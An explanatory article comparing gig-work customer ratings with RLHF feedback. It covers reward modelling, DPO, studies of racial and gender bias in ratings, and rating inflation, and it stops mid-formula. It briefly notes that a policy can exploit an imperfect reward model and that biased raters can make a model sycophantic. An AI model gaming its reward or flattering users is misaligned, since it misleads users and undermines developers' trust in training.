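# Biased raters as a training signal: what research on customer ratings implies for AI trained on human feedback

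## How do customer ratings and human feedback become targets that are optimised?

Ride-hailing and delivery companies ask customers to score the worker who served them, and the scores help decide who gets work, what it pays and who loses access to the app. Companies that build AI chatbots ask people to judge the chatbot's answers and use those judgements to train the model further, a practice usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both settings, the rating comes from a third-party rater, someone separate from both the organisation that uses the rating and the worker or model that receives it.

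In early research on gig work, Rosenblat, Levy and colleagues (2016) looked at Uber and argued in *Discriminating Tastes* that a rating system lets customers express racial preferences that the law forbids the company to act on. The company can then reward or dismiss drivers by score without considering race. Developers who use RLHF also turn outsiders' opinions into a number and act on it, so the same worry arises there. Whether it is justified depends a good deal on how ratings are collected and used, which differs more between the two systems than the word "rating" suggests.

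### From a star rating to a worker's income

At the end of an Uber trip, the app asks the rider to rate the driver from one to five stars, and it may ask why if the rider picks fewer than five. According to Uber's *How star ratings work*, the driver's score is the average of the last 500 ratings, and riders see it before and during a trip. Uber leaves some ratings out of the average. Its *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a set of slides about drivers in Minnesota, lists one- and two-star ratings from abusive riders, along with complaints about price, traffic, bad map directions and mechanical faults.

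Uber then compares the driver's average with a minimum that varies by city. In Minneapolis–St Paul it was 4.5, which Uber called the lowest in the country. A driver who nears the minimum gets warnings by email and text message. A driver who falls below it loses access until they complete a quality improvement course, then has several trips to raise the average. If it stays too low, Uber closes the account permanently. The usable part of the scale is therefore narrow. A driver who received only fours would lose their account, even though four stars out of five sounds like praise.

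Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025) adds that the company excludes ratings from "overly negative or biased riders". So Uber accepts that some raters distort the average. A filter like this should work best on a rider who gives nearly everyone low ratings. There is much less evidence for it to detect when many riders each occasionally withhold one star from drivers of a particular group.

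Delivery platforms more often use ratings to rank workers than to dismiss them, and ranking affects workers sooner. *The Gig Trap* (Human Rights Watch, 2025), which draws on interviews with 95 American platform workers, describes the system at Shipt, a grocery delivery company. Shipt averages a shopper's last fifty ratings, after dropping the single lowest, and offers the most lucrative orders to the shoppers with the highest averages. One shopper in Michigan told Human Rights Watch that her offers shrank after two customers gave her four stars. She usually made $200 on a Sunday, but that week she made less than $150. If all her other ratings were perfect, the two fours lowered her average from 5.00 to about 4.98. Under Shipt's rule, a difference that small can decide who sees an order first. Her account fits the rule, but demand for groceries also varies from one Sunday to the next, so it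 cannot establish how much of the loss came from the ratings.

Instacart, a competitor, once worked in much the same way. In May 2022 it switched to a cut-off, showing orders first to shoppers rated 4.7 or above and a few minutes later to everyone else. According to Instacart's *Shopping with quality*, a shopper's rating is based on their last 100 ratings. Instacart's *Expanding Access to Batches* describes ratings as one of several factors, along with accuracy and timeliness, that the company uses to match orders to shoppers when shoppers outnumber orders.

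Platforms can also use ratings to calculate pay. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own summary of their study, reports that on one home-services platform that did this, non-White workers made 91 cents for every dollar White workers made.

These companies optimise for ratings indirectly, through selection and incentives. Workers with high averages get more and better jobs, those with low averages are pushed off the platform, and workers who know this do what they can to get fives.

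### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic RLHF procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

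Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the language model produces two answers, A and B. A rater reads both and picks A. The record of that choice (the question, the chosen answer, the rejected answer) is a preference label. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, raters used an eight-point scale, with a strong preference for one answer at each end. The developers still reduced each rating to a binary signal before training the reward model, so a rater who barely preferred A and a rater who strongly preferred A contributed the same label. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 141 papers and describes pairwise comparison as a very limited way to give feedback, since people can also demonstrate, correct and comment.

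The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for any answer to any question. To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

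$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal reward scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. With a gap of 0.4, the higher-scoring answer's chance is $1/(1 + e^{-0.4})$, or about 60%, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave these probabilities unchanged, and no particular score can act as a cutoff the way 4.5 does at Uber.

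Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each choice, the model incurs a penalty of $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$, which is small when it scored the chosen answer well above the other and large when it scored the rejected answer higher. If a hundred raters compare A and B and sixty choose A, the total penalty is lowest when the gap between the two scores is $\log(60/40)$, or roughly 0.4. This gap reflects how often raters chose A, but not why. It would be the same whether all sixty chose A for its accuracy or ten of them chose it for its confident tone.

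Real datasets spread labels over many questions instead of putting a hundred raters on every pair. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used 33,000 prompts at this stage. The reward model has to generalise from these labels, so it picks up whatever features the chosen answers tend to share. If raters lean towards long answers across thousands of unrelated questions, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores.

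Next comes the policy, the term for the language model while it trains against the reward. The policy answers a fresh set of questions (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person needs to read these answers, because the reward model now stands in for the raters. It is an imperfect stand-in, and a policy that chases its score without limit will find answers that score well and are bad. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

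$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have drifted from those of the starting model. The smaller the developer sets $\beta$, the further the policy can move from that model to increase the reward, and the more closely it can fit any slight but consistent bias in the labels.

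Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the labels themselves, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measuring both against the starting model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and the pull towards the starting model, so a distortion in the labels still reaches the policy, but with no reward model in between.

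Developers usually run the procedure more than once. Labels work best on answers from the current family of models, so developers collect new labels from raters as the model changes. Meta's Llama 2, for example, went through five rounds of RLHF.

### Who rates the answers

Paid annotators supply much of the data behind the best-known chatbots. Developers buy their labour through specialist vendors, with contracts and long instruction documents that set out priorities and corner cases. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Lambert also asks whether annotators apply these instructions or their own values.

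Users are the second source of feedback. A chatbot may show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, or occasionally present two answers and ask which is better. Some companies train on these clicks, and others use them only to compare models. Users have no instruction document and decide for themselves whether to click, so they are the group most similar to Uber's riders.

The third kind of rater is an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person. Anthropic's Constitutional AI popularised the approach, in which a model reads two answers and a written principle, then selects the answer that fits the principle better. Each judgement costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. But Lambert also warns that human preference data commonly favours long answers, certain formatting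 and agreement with the user, so the rule is more believable if it means only that people err in more varied ways than copies of one model do.

### Noise, bias against the rated, and rater difference

"Noise" and "bias" in that rule cover several faults, and they call for different treatment.

Random noise is variation with no pattern. Uber tells its drivers that a new driver's average fluctuates for the first 50 to 100 trips, because a single bad rating weighs heavily when there are few others. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen that offered two answers with nearly the same content. A choice between them is nearly random, yet it produces a label like any other. More data reduces noise. If individual ratings scatter by half a star, an average of 50 will typically be off by about 0.07 stars and an average of 500 by about 0.02.

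A rating is biased against the person being rated when it shifts with demographic cues while quality stays the same. On the home-services platform, customers were less likely to give five stars to a non-White worker than to a White one, and *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* attributes the gap to subtle prejudice about workers who had performed well. An AI counterpart would be an annotator who sees the same advice in standard American English and in African American English, and keeps choosing the standard version. Collecting more ratings does not remove this bias. If one rider in ten takes off a star because of a driver's race, the driver's average drops by about 0.1, whether it covers 50 trips or 500.

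Rater difference is a systematic gap between groups of people who judge the same thing. InfoNegocios Miami's *People of color get so used to discrimination in stores*, an article by the researchers behind the finding, reports that people from underrepresented ethnic and racial groups rate poor service less harshly than white people do. Two equally careless workers with different customers would therefore end up with different average ratings, even if neither group held anything against them. In AI training, a similar gap can open between the person who wrote a question and someone who only reads it. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the same person should write the prompt and label the answers, because a rater who holds the belief in the question may reward an answer for endorsing it. A model that learns this habit of agreement is called sycophantic.

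Pooling labels can hide differences between raters. A 60% majority for answer A can come from raters who all found the choice difficult, or from two camps, a larger one firmly for A and a smaller one firmly for B. A reward model that gives each answer a single score fits the same gap of 0.4 between A and B in both cases.

### Where the two systems part ways

Findings about customers do not automatically apply to RLHF, because the raters' situations differ. Uber tells riders that drivers with low ratings may lose access to the platform, so a rider choosing a rating may be thinking of the driver's job. A person comparing two chatbot answers has no such reason to be kind. What the raters judge also differs, but less clearly, because a text has no race or sex but can contain a dialect, name or reference that suggests one. Customers usually score a single service while RLHF raters usually compare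 answers, but a thumbs-down on a single answer is an absolute rating, much like a star rating.

| | Customer ratings | Feedback on AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater judges | A worker, who has a demographic identity | A text, which has none of its own but may contain cues to one |
| Form of the judgement | Absolute: stars for one worker | Usually comparative: the better of two answers |
| Stakes visible to the rater | A low score can cost a person income or work | No individual's livelihood depends on the answer |
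| Use of the signal | The platform ranks, pays or removes workers one by one | The developer retrains a model on pooled labels, and the result reaches all of its users |

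## How large is demographic bias in customer ratings, and how is it measured?

White workers on the home-services platform had higher ratings than non-White workers. That alone does not show that customers were biased. The White workers might have done better work, or they might have had more generous customers. If random noise averages out, the gap between two groups of workers has three parts:

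$$\text{gap in ratings} = \text{gap in quality} + \text{gap from having different customers} + \text{bias}$$

Researchers observe only the total rating, so to find the bias they have to measure the other two parts or compare workers for whom both are zero. Hekman, Aquino and colleagues, in *Examination of Whether and How Racial and Gender Biases Influence Customer Satisfaction* (2010), explain that this is hard because the rating is often the only record of an employee's quality, and it mixes performance with bias. They also expect customers to be more biased than supervisors, because customers are anonymous, have no training and never have to justify a score, and because surveys ask for their opinion of the service instead of what the employee did.

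Researchers can statistically adjust real ratings for differences between workers, but the adjustment is only as good as the records of those differences. They can also run an experiment in which people rate identical work under different names or faces. This keeps quality equal, but the raters are study participants rather than customers. A third option is to find a natural experiment, where a rule or event has the same effect as random assignment, such as a restaurant rota that assigns customers to servers in turn. Natural experiments are rare, and a result from one company may not hold at another.

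### Adjusting real ratings: TaskRabbit and Fiverr

In late 2015, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues collected about 13,500 worker profiles from TaskRabbit, where people hire help with chores such as cleaning and moving, and Fiverr, where they buy online work such as logo design. Their paper, *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), compares workers while controlling for factors such as time on the site and recent activity. Neither site listed race or gender in a usable form, so the researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge both from profile photos. These judgments suit the question because customers also react to the race and gender they perceive.

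On TaskRabbit, the odds of having a higher rating were about 26% lower for a Black worker than for a comparable White worker. The average scores were close, though, at 0.97 for Black workers and 0.98 for White workers on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median worker in both groups had a perfect score. The racial gap appeared even though customers could give only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Black workers had lower ratings in each of the four large cities that the researchers examined separately, but only New York's gap was statistically significant.

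On Fiverr, where customers gave one to five stars, White workers averaged 3.3 and Black workers 3.0. These averages seem to count workers with no ratings as zeros, because the median worker without a photo had a score of 0, which no customer can give. The 0.3 difference is therefore not a reliable measure of how differently customers rated the two groups. Black workers also had 38% fewer reviews than comparable White workers, and if more of them had no ratings at all, their average would be lower even if every customer who rated them was fair. The regression also found lower ratings for Black workers, but it has the same problem if it used the same scores.

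Even with statistical controls, estimates of bias can be too high or too low. Neither site records workmanship directly, so a real difference in quality could look like bias. TaskRabbit gave "Elite" status to active workers with 98% positive reviews, and Hannák and colleagues controlled for that status. If a Black worker lacks Elite status because of biased ratings, the regression compares that worker with White workers who also lack it, so the estimate misses part of the effect of bias. The profiles also leave out anyone who had already quit, including workers who left because of bad ratings.

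It is also unclear how much these ratings affected who got hired. TaskRabbit's search results ranked Black men below White men with similar records, which fits Black men's lower ratings. But the results ranked Black women above White men even though Black women also had lower ratings, so something other than ratings must have influenced the order. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Study finds racial & gender discrimination on gig economy websites*, TaskRabbit said reviews carried relatively little weight in its rankings, and Fiverr disputed the study's results.

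### Measuring quality separately: doctors and restaurant servers

Hekman and colleagues studied all 113 primary care doctors at an American health organisation, using 12,091 patient surveys. Unlike Hannák and colleagues, they also had measures of performance that did not come from customers: how much work each doctor did in a day, how many emails the doctor sent to patients, and how reliably the doctor prescribed two recommended types of drug to patients with cardiovascular disease. None of these measures differed significantly by race or gender.

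Female doctors still had lower patient satisfaction after controls for performance, patients' age and health, and other factors. Based on the regression coefficient, their share of "excellent" ratings was about five percentage points lower. The gap for non-White doctors was smaller and not statistically significant. Ratings affected pay here too, since doctors with above-average satisfaction received a 4% bonus.

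The main finding was that female and non-White doctors received less credit for good performance. Male doctors who prescribed the heart drugs more reliably had more satisfied patients, but female doctors who did so did not. The same gap appeared between White and non-White doctors. Non-White doctors who got through more work had less satisfied patients, which was not true of White doctors.

The racial results are weak evidence because only 13 of the doctors were not White. Ten were Asian or Pacific Islander, two were Black and one was Native American. The performance measures also don't match the survey, which asked about attention, thoroughness and the chance to ask questions. Patients cannot see, for example, how often a doctor prescribes statins to everyone else. So the measures rule out some differences in quality, but not differences in bedside manner, which is much of what patients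 were judging.

A study of an American restaurant chain better accounts for the possibility that workers served different kinds of customers. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality*, written by one of the researchers, describes 259,281 customer surveys from 25 restaurants in the Pacific Northwest in 2016. The restaurants assigned customers to servers in rotation, so each server should have had a similar mix of them. The researchers inferred race and gender from servers' names and controlled for experience, sales skill, speed, workload and how crowded the restaurant was.

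Minority servers' ratings were 0.6% lower than White servers', and women's were 0.8% lower than men's. White women and minority servers of both sexes scored 1.0% to 1.3% below White men. The median server averaged 8.75 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the overall gap for women is about 0.07 points. The gap matters because managers used the ratings to evaluate staff, and servers' averages were so close together that losing 0.1 points would move a server from the 50th percentile to the 42nd.

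The servers could have differed in ways that the company did not record, such as warmth, so the researchers ran two further checks. First, they compared loyalty-programme members with other customers, reasoning that a server's warmth should affect both groups equally, while stereotypes should matter less to regulars who know the staff. Brookings reports that the racial bias was closely linked to customers' uncertainty about the service, which fits this account, but that the gender bias seemed to have more to do with men's higher status in the industry. Second, the researchers controlled for each server's past ratings, which should already reflect warmth. Past ratings are a noisy measure of warmth, however, so this check can miss some real differences between servers. The survey also asked how likely customers were to recommend the *restaurant*, so a server's rating included opinions about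 the food.

### The five-star gap on the home-services platform

Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles published their study of the home-services platform in *Nature* in 2025. They used the company's records of 100,759 jobs in the United States and Canada and 69,971 customer ratings, according to Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system*. Under the five-star system, White workers averaged 4.79 and non-White workers 4.72. White workers received five stars 86.9% of the time and non-White workers 83.4%, according to the Rotman School of Management's *When star ratings turn sour*. That is a difference of 3.5 percentage points, though Rice Business' *Thumbs Up* gives both 3.5 and 3.9.

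The researchers think five-star scales let customers mark a worker down slightly while still believing they gave a good rating. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five-star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism* gives the example of dropping from five stars to four. But the averages suggest this cannot be the whole explanation. If an extra 3.5% of customers had given four stars instead of five, the average would have fallen by 0.035 stars, only half of the gap. Assuming both sets of figures describe the same ratings, the other half must come from non-White workers getting more ratings of three stars or fewer. It is harder to think of three stars as praise. Those ratings could reflect stronger prejudice or some real difference in the work.

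Two other findings suggest that bias was involved. The gap vanished when the platform replaced stars with thumbs without telling customers in advance. A lasting difference in quality would not obviously disappear with a change of scale, although a two-option scale could hide a small one. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* also reports online experiments in which workers performed equally well. Participants with "modern racist" beliefs, meaning a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality, were more likely to give non-White workers low ratings on the five-star scale. Bias therefore seems likely to explain at least some of the 0.07-star gap, but we can't tell from the experiments whether it explains all of it.

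### How 0.07 stars became 9% of income

Non-White workers' ratings were 0.07 stars lower, about 1.5% of the average rating, but they earned 9% less, so the pay formula must have magnified the gap.

The platform gave each worker a share of the revenue from a job, and a lower average rating reduced that share on later jobs. Franklin reports that a difference of a tenth of a star or less could put a worker in a lower pay bracket. Suppose workers rated 4.75 or higher keep 50% of the price and everyone else keeps 45%. On a $200 job, a worker with the White average of 4.79 makes $100, while a worker with the non-White average of 4.72 makes $90 for the same work, a 10% difference in pay from a 1.5% difference in ratings.

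Not every worker is close to a bracket boundary, so the average effect on a group is smaller than the effect on a worker who crosses one. If brackets were 0.1 stars wide and workers' averages were spread evenly across them, taking 0.07 stars from everyone would move 70% of workers down a bracket. Dropping a bracket would then have to reduce pay by about 13% to produce a 9% gap overall, which is a large reduction but a possible one.

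The study found that a pay formula with brackets can turn a rating gap too small for any customer to notice into a substantial loss of income. This finding is better supported than Franklin's calculation that a 9% pay gap would cost a worker on $40,000 a year $3,600 "purely due to biased ratings". That claim is too strong because it assumes that the whole rating gap was bias and that the whole pay gap came from ratings, not from differences in the jobs that workers did.

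### Experiments with identical work

Experiments can test for bias by keeping the quality of service the same. Hekman and colleagues showed 86 students one of three versions of a video in which a bookstore clerk helps a customer. The script, setting and camera angles were the same, but the clerk was a White man, a White woman or a Black man. Students gave the White man higher satisfaction ratings, according to Northwest Asian Weekly's *White bias not just in our minds* (2009). The groups were small, averaging fewer than 30 students per video. Apparently only one actor played each clerk, so the result could partly reflect how likeable the actors were.

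Thebault-Spieker, Kluver and colleagues (2017) ran a larger set of experiments, reported in *Simulation Experiments On (The Absence of) Ratings Bias in Reputation Systems*. They expected to find bias and planned to test ways of reducing it, but found none.

In the first experiment, 246 people on Mechanical Turk read a critique of a student essay and rated the freelancer who had supposedly written the critique from one to five stars. A photo showed the freelancer as a Black or White man or woman, always named Alex. Some participants saw a good critique and others saw one with sentences missing. Participants rated the freelancer 0.64 stars higher for the good critique, so they were paying attention, but neither the freelancer's race nor gender made a significant difference.

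The researchers then tried to make bias easier to detect. For the second experiment, with 217 participants, they chose names that were popular within each demographic group and showed the photo again on a separate rating page. In the third, 105 participants each rated four workers, one for each combination of race and gender. In the fourth, 250 participants rated short biographies of musicians, because critiques might be too abstract to judge. The largest difference by race or gender in any of the experiments was 0.07 stars, and half of the differences favoured Black workers or women.

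Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, so the researchers also calculated how likely a bias of 0.2 stars or more was. They began by treating every possible distribution of ratings as equally likely. If $c_k$ participants gave $k$ stars, the updated distribution is

$$\text{Dirichlet}(1 + c_1,\ 1 + c_2,\ \ldots,\ 1 + c_5)$$

The Dirichlet is a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, here the chances of each star rating. The researchers drw 10,000 samples from it for each group of workers and counted how often White workers' average rating was at least 0.2 stars higher than Black workers'. The third experiment needed a variant because each person gave several ratings. Across the four experiments, White workers had an advantage of at least that size in 18%, 3%, 4% and 1% of samples, and men had one over women in 12%, 18%, 8% and 3%. The researchers could therefore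 rule out a bias of 0.2 stars with 95% confidence in three of the four tests for race, but only one for gender.

### Why the two results are compatible

The home-services study found racial bias and these experiments did not, but the results are compatible. The bias in the home-services study was 0.07 stars, and experiments that rule out a bias of 0.2 stars provide little evidence about one that small.

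The experiments were also too small to detect a gap of 0.07 stars. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one star, researchers need roughly 3,200 raters per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. The largest experiment had about 125 per group. Pooling the three in which each participant rated one worker gives about 360 per group, which is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.2 stars, but not one much smaller.

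Thebault-Spieker and colleagues chose 0.2 stars because they thought a smaller loss would not ruin a good worker. About 80% of freelancers on oDesk, now Upwork, averaged above 4.75, and a reported cut-off for Uber drivers was 4.6. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues acknowledged that losing 0.2 stars could still hurt workers with lower averages. On the home-services platform, a rating gap about a third of that size accompanied a 9% gap in income. A finding of no bias above 0.2 stars therefore does not rule out a smaller bias that affects workers' pay.

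The experiments are still evidence against the idea that people rating gig work take off half a star for race, and they show that the quality of the work mattered far more. The raters were paid crowd workers judging text that someone else had ordered, so they were more like AI annotators than Uber riders. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues suggested that people with no stake in a task may show less bias, though they noted that earlier experiments had found bias among students who had no stake either. They also pointed out that developers increasingly train intelligent systems on the judgements of people with no stake.

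### Do people hide bias from researchers?

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, could also explain the null result. Someone rating a plumber on their phone has little reason to think about how the rating will look, but participants in an online study know that someone is studying them, and many can guess why they are seeing photos of Black and White workers. The home-services researchers warn that social desirability may hide small effects in online panels, and think the problem has become worse as race has become more prominent in public debate.

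Social desirability may be part of the answer. The participants who rated four workers in a row, one of each race and gender combination, had an especially good chance of guessing the study's purpose. But Thebault-Spieker and colleagues point out that people also knew they were being studied in the older experiments that found bias, sometimes with a researcher in the room. The home-services team found bias in online panels too, at least among participants with stronger racist beliefs. And if every null result from a panel means that participants hid their bias, no panel could count as evidence against bias. Sample size is the simpler explanation here, because it would be enough to explain the failure to find bias even if every participant had been candid.

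Crowd workers do gig work themselves, so they may sympathise more than customers do with the people they rate. They are also used to judging a task by its instructions. The photos in these experiments all showed people in grey T-shirts against a white background, without the clothes and surroundings that might prompt a stereotype on a real profile.

### Which workers get lower ratings?

The studies use different scales, so their gaps are easier to compare as percentages of the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores.

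| Setting | Comparison | Gap in average rating | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-services platform, men only | Non-White below White | 0.07 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 1.8% |
| TaskRabbit | Black below White | about 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1 | about 1% |
| Restaurants | Minority below White | about 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 10 | 0.5% |
| Restaurants | Women below men | about 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 10 | 0.7% |
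| Mechanical Turk experiments | Race or gender, in either direction | 0.07 or less on a scale of 1 to 5 | 1.8% or less |

Real customers rated racial minority workers lower than White workers by about 0.5% to 2% of the scale. The evidence is most consistent for Black workers, who received lower ratings on both TaskRabbit and Fiverr, but those studies had the weakest controls for quality. The home-services and restaurant averages combine all non-White workers, so they could hide a large penalty for one group and none for another. Hannák and colleagues found in their regression that Asian workers on Fiverr received lower ratings than White workers, but they wrote in their summary that Asian workers' ratings were higher. They did not use Hispanic as a category.

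Results for women vary more. Women received lower ratings than men as doctors and restaurant servers but higher ratings on Fiverr, and there was no significant difference on TaskRabbit. Women on Fiverr did especially well in database work, where they were 14% of workers. Hannák and colleagues suggest that women may have to be exceptionally good to succeed in male-dominated fields. If so, the women who remain do better work than the average man, and equal ratings would be a sign of bias.

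Discrimination can also happen before anyone gives a rating. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues cite a ride-hailing study by Ge and others, in which drivers gave Black and White passengers similar ratings. But Uber drivers in the study cancelled on men with Black-sounding names more than twice as often as on other men. Only drivers who completed a trip could rate the passenger, so the drivers least willing to serve Black passengers were also the least likely to rate them.

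## Why do customer ratings inflate, and can AI feedback inflate in the same way?

The demographic gaps in customer ratings are small, but most workers' ratings also fall within a narrow range. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) found that this range used to be much wider in one large marketplace. Ratings there climbed for years until most were perfect, and the researchers attribute more than half of the climb to customers lowering their standards.

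### Rising averages in five marketplaces

The marketplace is an online labour market where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming or data entry. After a job, the employer rates the freelancer from one to five stars on six aspects of the work, including skill and communication, and the platform combines these into one score. The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of jobs with a full five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years, while the share with three stars or fewer fell from nearly 30% to almost none.

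Filippas and colleagues found rising averages in four other marketplaces: a competing labour market, a home-sharing site, a site for renting out a durable good, and a market for local services. All of them prevent people from answering a bad rating with a bad rating. In the main labour market, for example, neither side sees its own rating until both have submitted one or two weeks have passed. For the other four, the researchers had only ratings over time, so the rise could have a different cause in each.

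### Better work or lower standards?

Ratings can rise because customers are happier. Freelancers may have become better at their work, or the platform better at matching them with employers. To separate such improvements from inflation, Filippas and colleagues needed another measure of satisfaction that does not inflate, or inflates more slowly. They used the comments employers write next to their star ratings.

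They trained a model to predict the star rating from the comment, using 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter of their data, and then applied it to later comments. The real average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the model's predictions rose only to 4.25. By the standards of the first quarter, then, employers' comments had improved by 0.29 stars while their ratings had improved by 0.90:

$$\text{share due to lower standards} = \frac{4.86 - 4.25}{4.86 - 3.96} \approx 68\%$$

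With a larger training set from a later period, the share was 57%. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) also compared identical sentences from 2008 and 2015 and found that the same sentence came with a rating 0.11 stars higher in 2015, about half of the total rise of 0.21 stars. In one example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

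The estimated share of the rise due to lower standards has changed a good deal between versions of the research. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, put it at "at least 35-45%", and their comparison of sentences gave only about 30%. The 2019 version leaves out jobs worth $10 or less, and its average starts at 3.96 instead of 3.75, which makes the total rise smaller. The 2020 version keeps the higher figure of more than 50%. The published article (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) also splits the rise between satisfaction and inflation. Because the method gives shares from 30% to 68% on nearly the same data, it supports the claim that inflation was substantial, but not a precise share.

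Filippas and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because written praise can inflate too, so work that once earned a "good" may now earn a "great". But the estimates could also be too high. A comment like "thank you" reveals little about how satisfied the employer was, so the model will predict a rating close to the average from its training period, when ratings were lower. If employers became happier but kept writing "thank you", the calculation would count their increased satisfaction as inflation. The comparison of sentences has the same weakness, though less so for a word like "terrible". The researchers tested for several kinds of selection bias in the written comments and found none, which supports the estimates but doesn't guarantee that they are lower bounds.

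Private ratings are better evidence that inflation happens. In April 2013 the platform began asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to the freelancer or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% gave four stars or more in public. Almost nobody praised a freelancer in private but not in public. Filippas and colleagues also found that employers who were unhappy in private were much more likely to leave no public rating, so public averages leave out some of the worst experiences.

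In June 2014 the platform changed the private question to a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next eight months the average private rating fell, while the average public rating for the same jobs rose slightly. Better work cannot easily explain this divergence. But the comparison is short, and public ratings were already near their maximum, so it cannot show how much of the earlier rise was inflation.

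### Why honest bad ratings become rare

Filippas and colleagues think employers avoid bad ratings because giving one has a cost. The freelancer may complain or refuse to work for them again, and the employer may feel guilty about harming someone's prospects. They put this into a simple model with two possible ratings, good and bad. An employer who received bad work gets some benefit $b$ from rating it honestly. A bad rating lowers the worker's pay on the next job by $\Delta w$, and employer $i$ feels a fraction $c_i$ of that loss. The employer gives a false good rating if

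$$b \le c_i \, \Delta w$$

The size of $\Delta w$ depends on what future employers infer from a rating, and so on how honest other raters are. If a share $p$ of employers rate bad work honestly, then

$$\Delta w = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H - q_L)^2}{k(1 - pk)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of workers who are highly skilled, $q_H$ is the chance that a highly skilled worker does a job well, $q_L$ is the same chance for a less skilled worker, and $k$ is the overall chance of a bad job.

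Suppose half of the workers are highly skilled and do 90% of jobs well, the others do 50% well, and a job done well is worth $100. If everyone rates honestly, getting a bad rating instead of a good one costs a worker about $19 on the next job. If almost no one does, a good rating reveals little about a worker's skill, and the loss falls to about $13. An employer who feels 30% of the worker's loss and values honesty at $5 will lie about a bad job when everyone else is honest, because the truth would cost the employer $5.70. When almost everyone else lies, that cost falls to $4, which is less than honesty is worth to the employer, so they tell the truth. The market settles at the level of honesty where no one wants to switch. If employers care little enough about honesty, everyone gives good ratings whatever the quality of the work.

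In the model, a market that starts out honest inflates quickly and then levels off, as ratings do in the data. But the model does not capture Filippas and colleagues' verbal explanation that a given low score does more damage as ratings rise. In the model, the damage shrinks from $19 to $13. The verbal explanation requires a scale with more than two steps. When most freelancers average four stars, another four does no harm. Once most of them average close to five, a four looks like a warning, and a mildly disappointed employer gives a five to avoid sending one. That raises the average again and makes the next four look worse. Uber's 4.5-star minimum has a similar effect, because a four counts toward removing the driver. This account is plausible and fits the long rise better than the two-rating model does, but the researchers do not derive it formally.

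### What happened when private ratings became public

In March 2015 the platform announced that it would use the private ratings to calculate a new score for each freelancer's profile. It updated the score only after five new ratings, so that freelancers could not tell which employer had given which rating. If employers had been candid because their ratings had no consequences, they should have become more generous after this change.

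Before the change, private ratings closely matched predictions from employers' written comments. Afterwards only the ratings rose, opening a gap that averaged about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale and grew by roughly 0.011 points a month. Filippas and colleagues calculate that at this pace the average rating would reach the maximum in about seven years. This projection probably overstates the later part of the rise, since public ratings had risen more slowly as they neared the maximum.

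Filippas and colleagues argue that the result points to guilt. Freelancers could not identify an employer who had rated them badly, so fear of retaliation should not have mattered. They cite supporting evidence from Airbnb, where the share of five-star reviews barely fell after the company began hiding each side's review until both were in. But awkwardness could also explain the result. Once the private score appeared on profiles, freelancers had a reason to ask for a high one, and some employers may have found it awkward to agree and then give a low one. Either way, anonymity did not keep ratings candid once they could affect someone's income.

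Customers rate most honestly when their rating has no effect on the worker, so any platform that uses ratings to decide who gets work will get less honest ones.

### What a crowded top of the scale hides

Because ratings stop at five stars, inflation can't raise them all by the same amount, so customers can't correct for it by subtracting, say, half a star from each. Suppose an excellent freelancer used to get fives and a good one fours. After inflation both get fives, and customers can't recover the difference by adjusting the ratings.

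Filippas and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how much one can learn from an uncertain outcome, to describe the loss. If a share $p$ of jobs get five stars, then finding out whether a particular job did conveys at most

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

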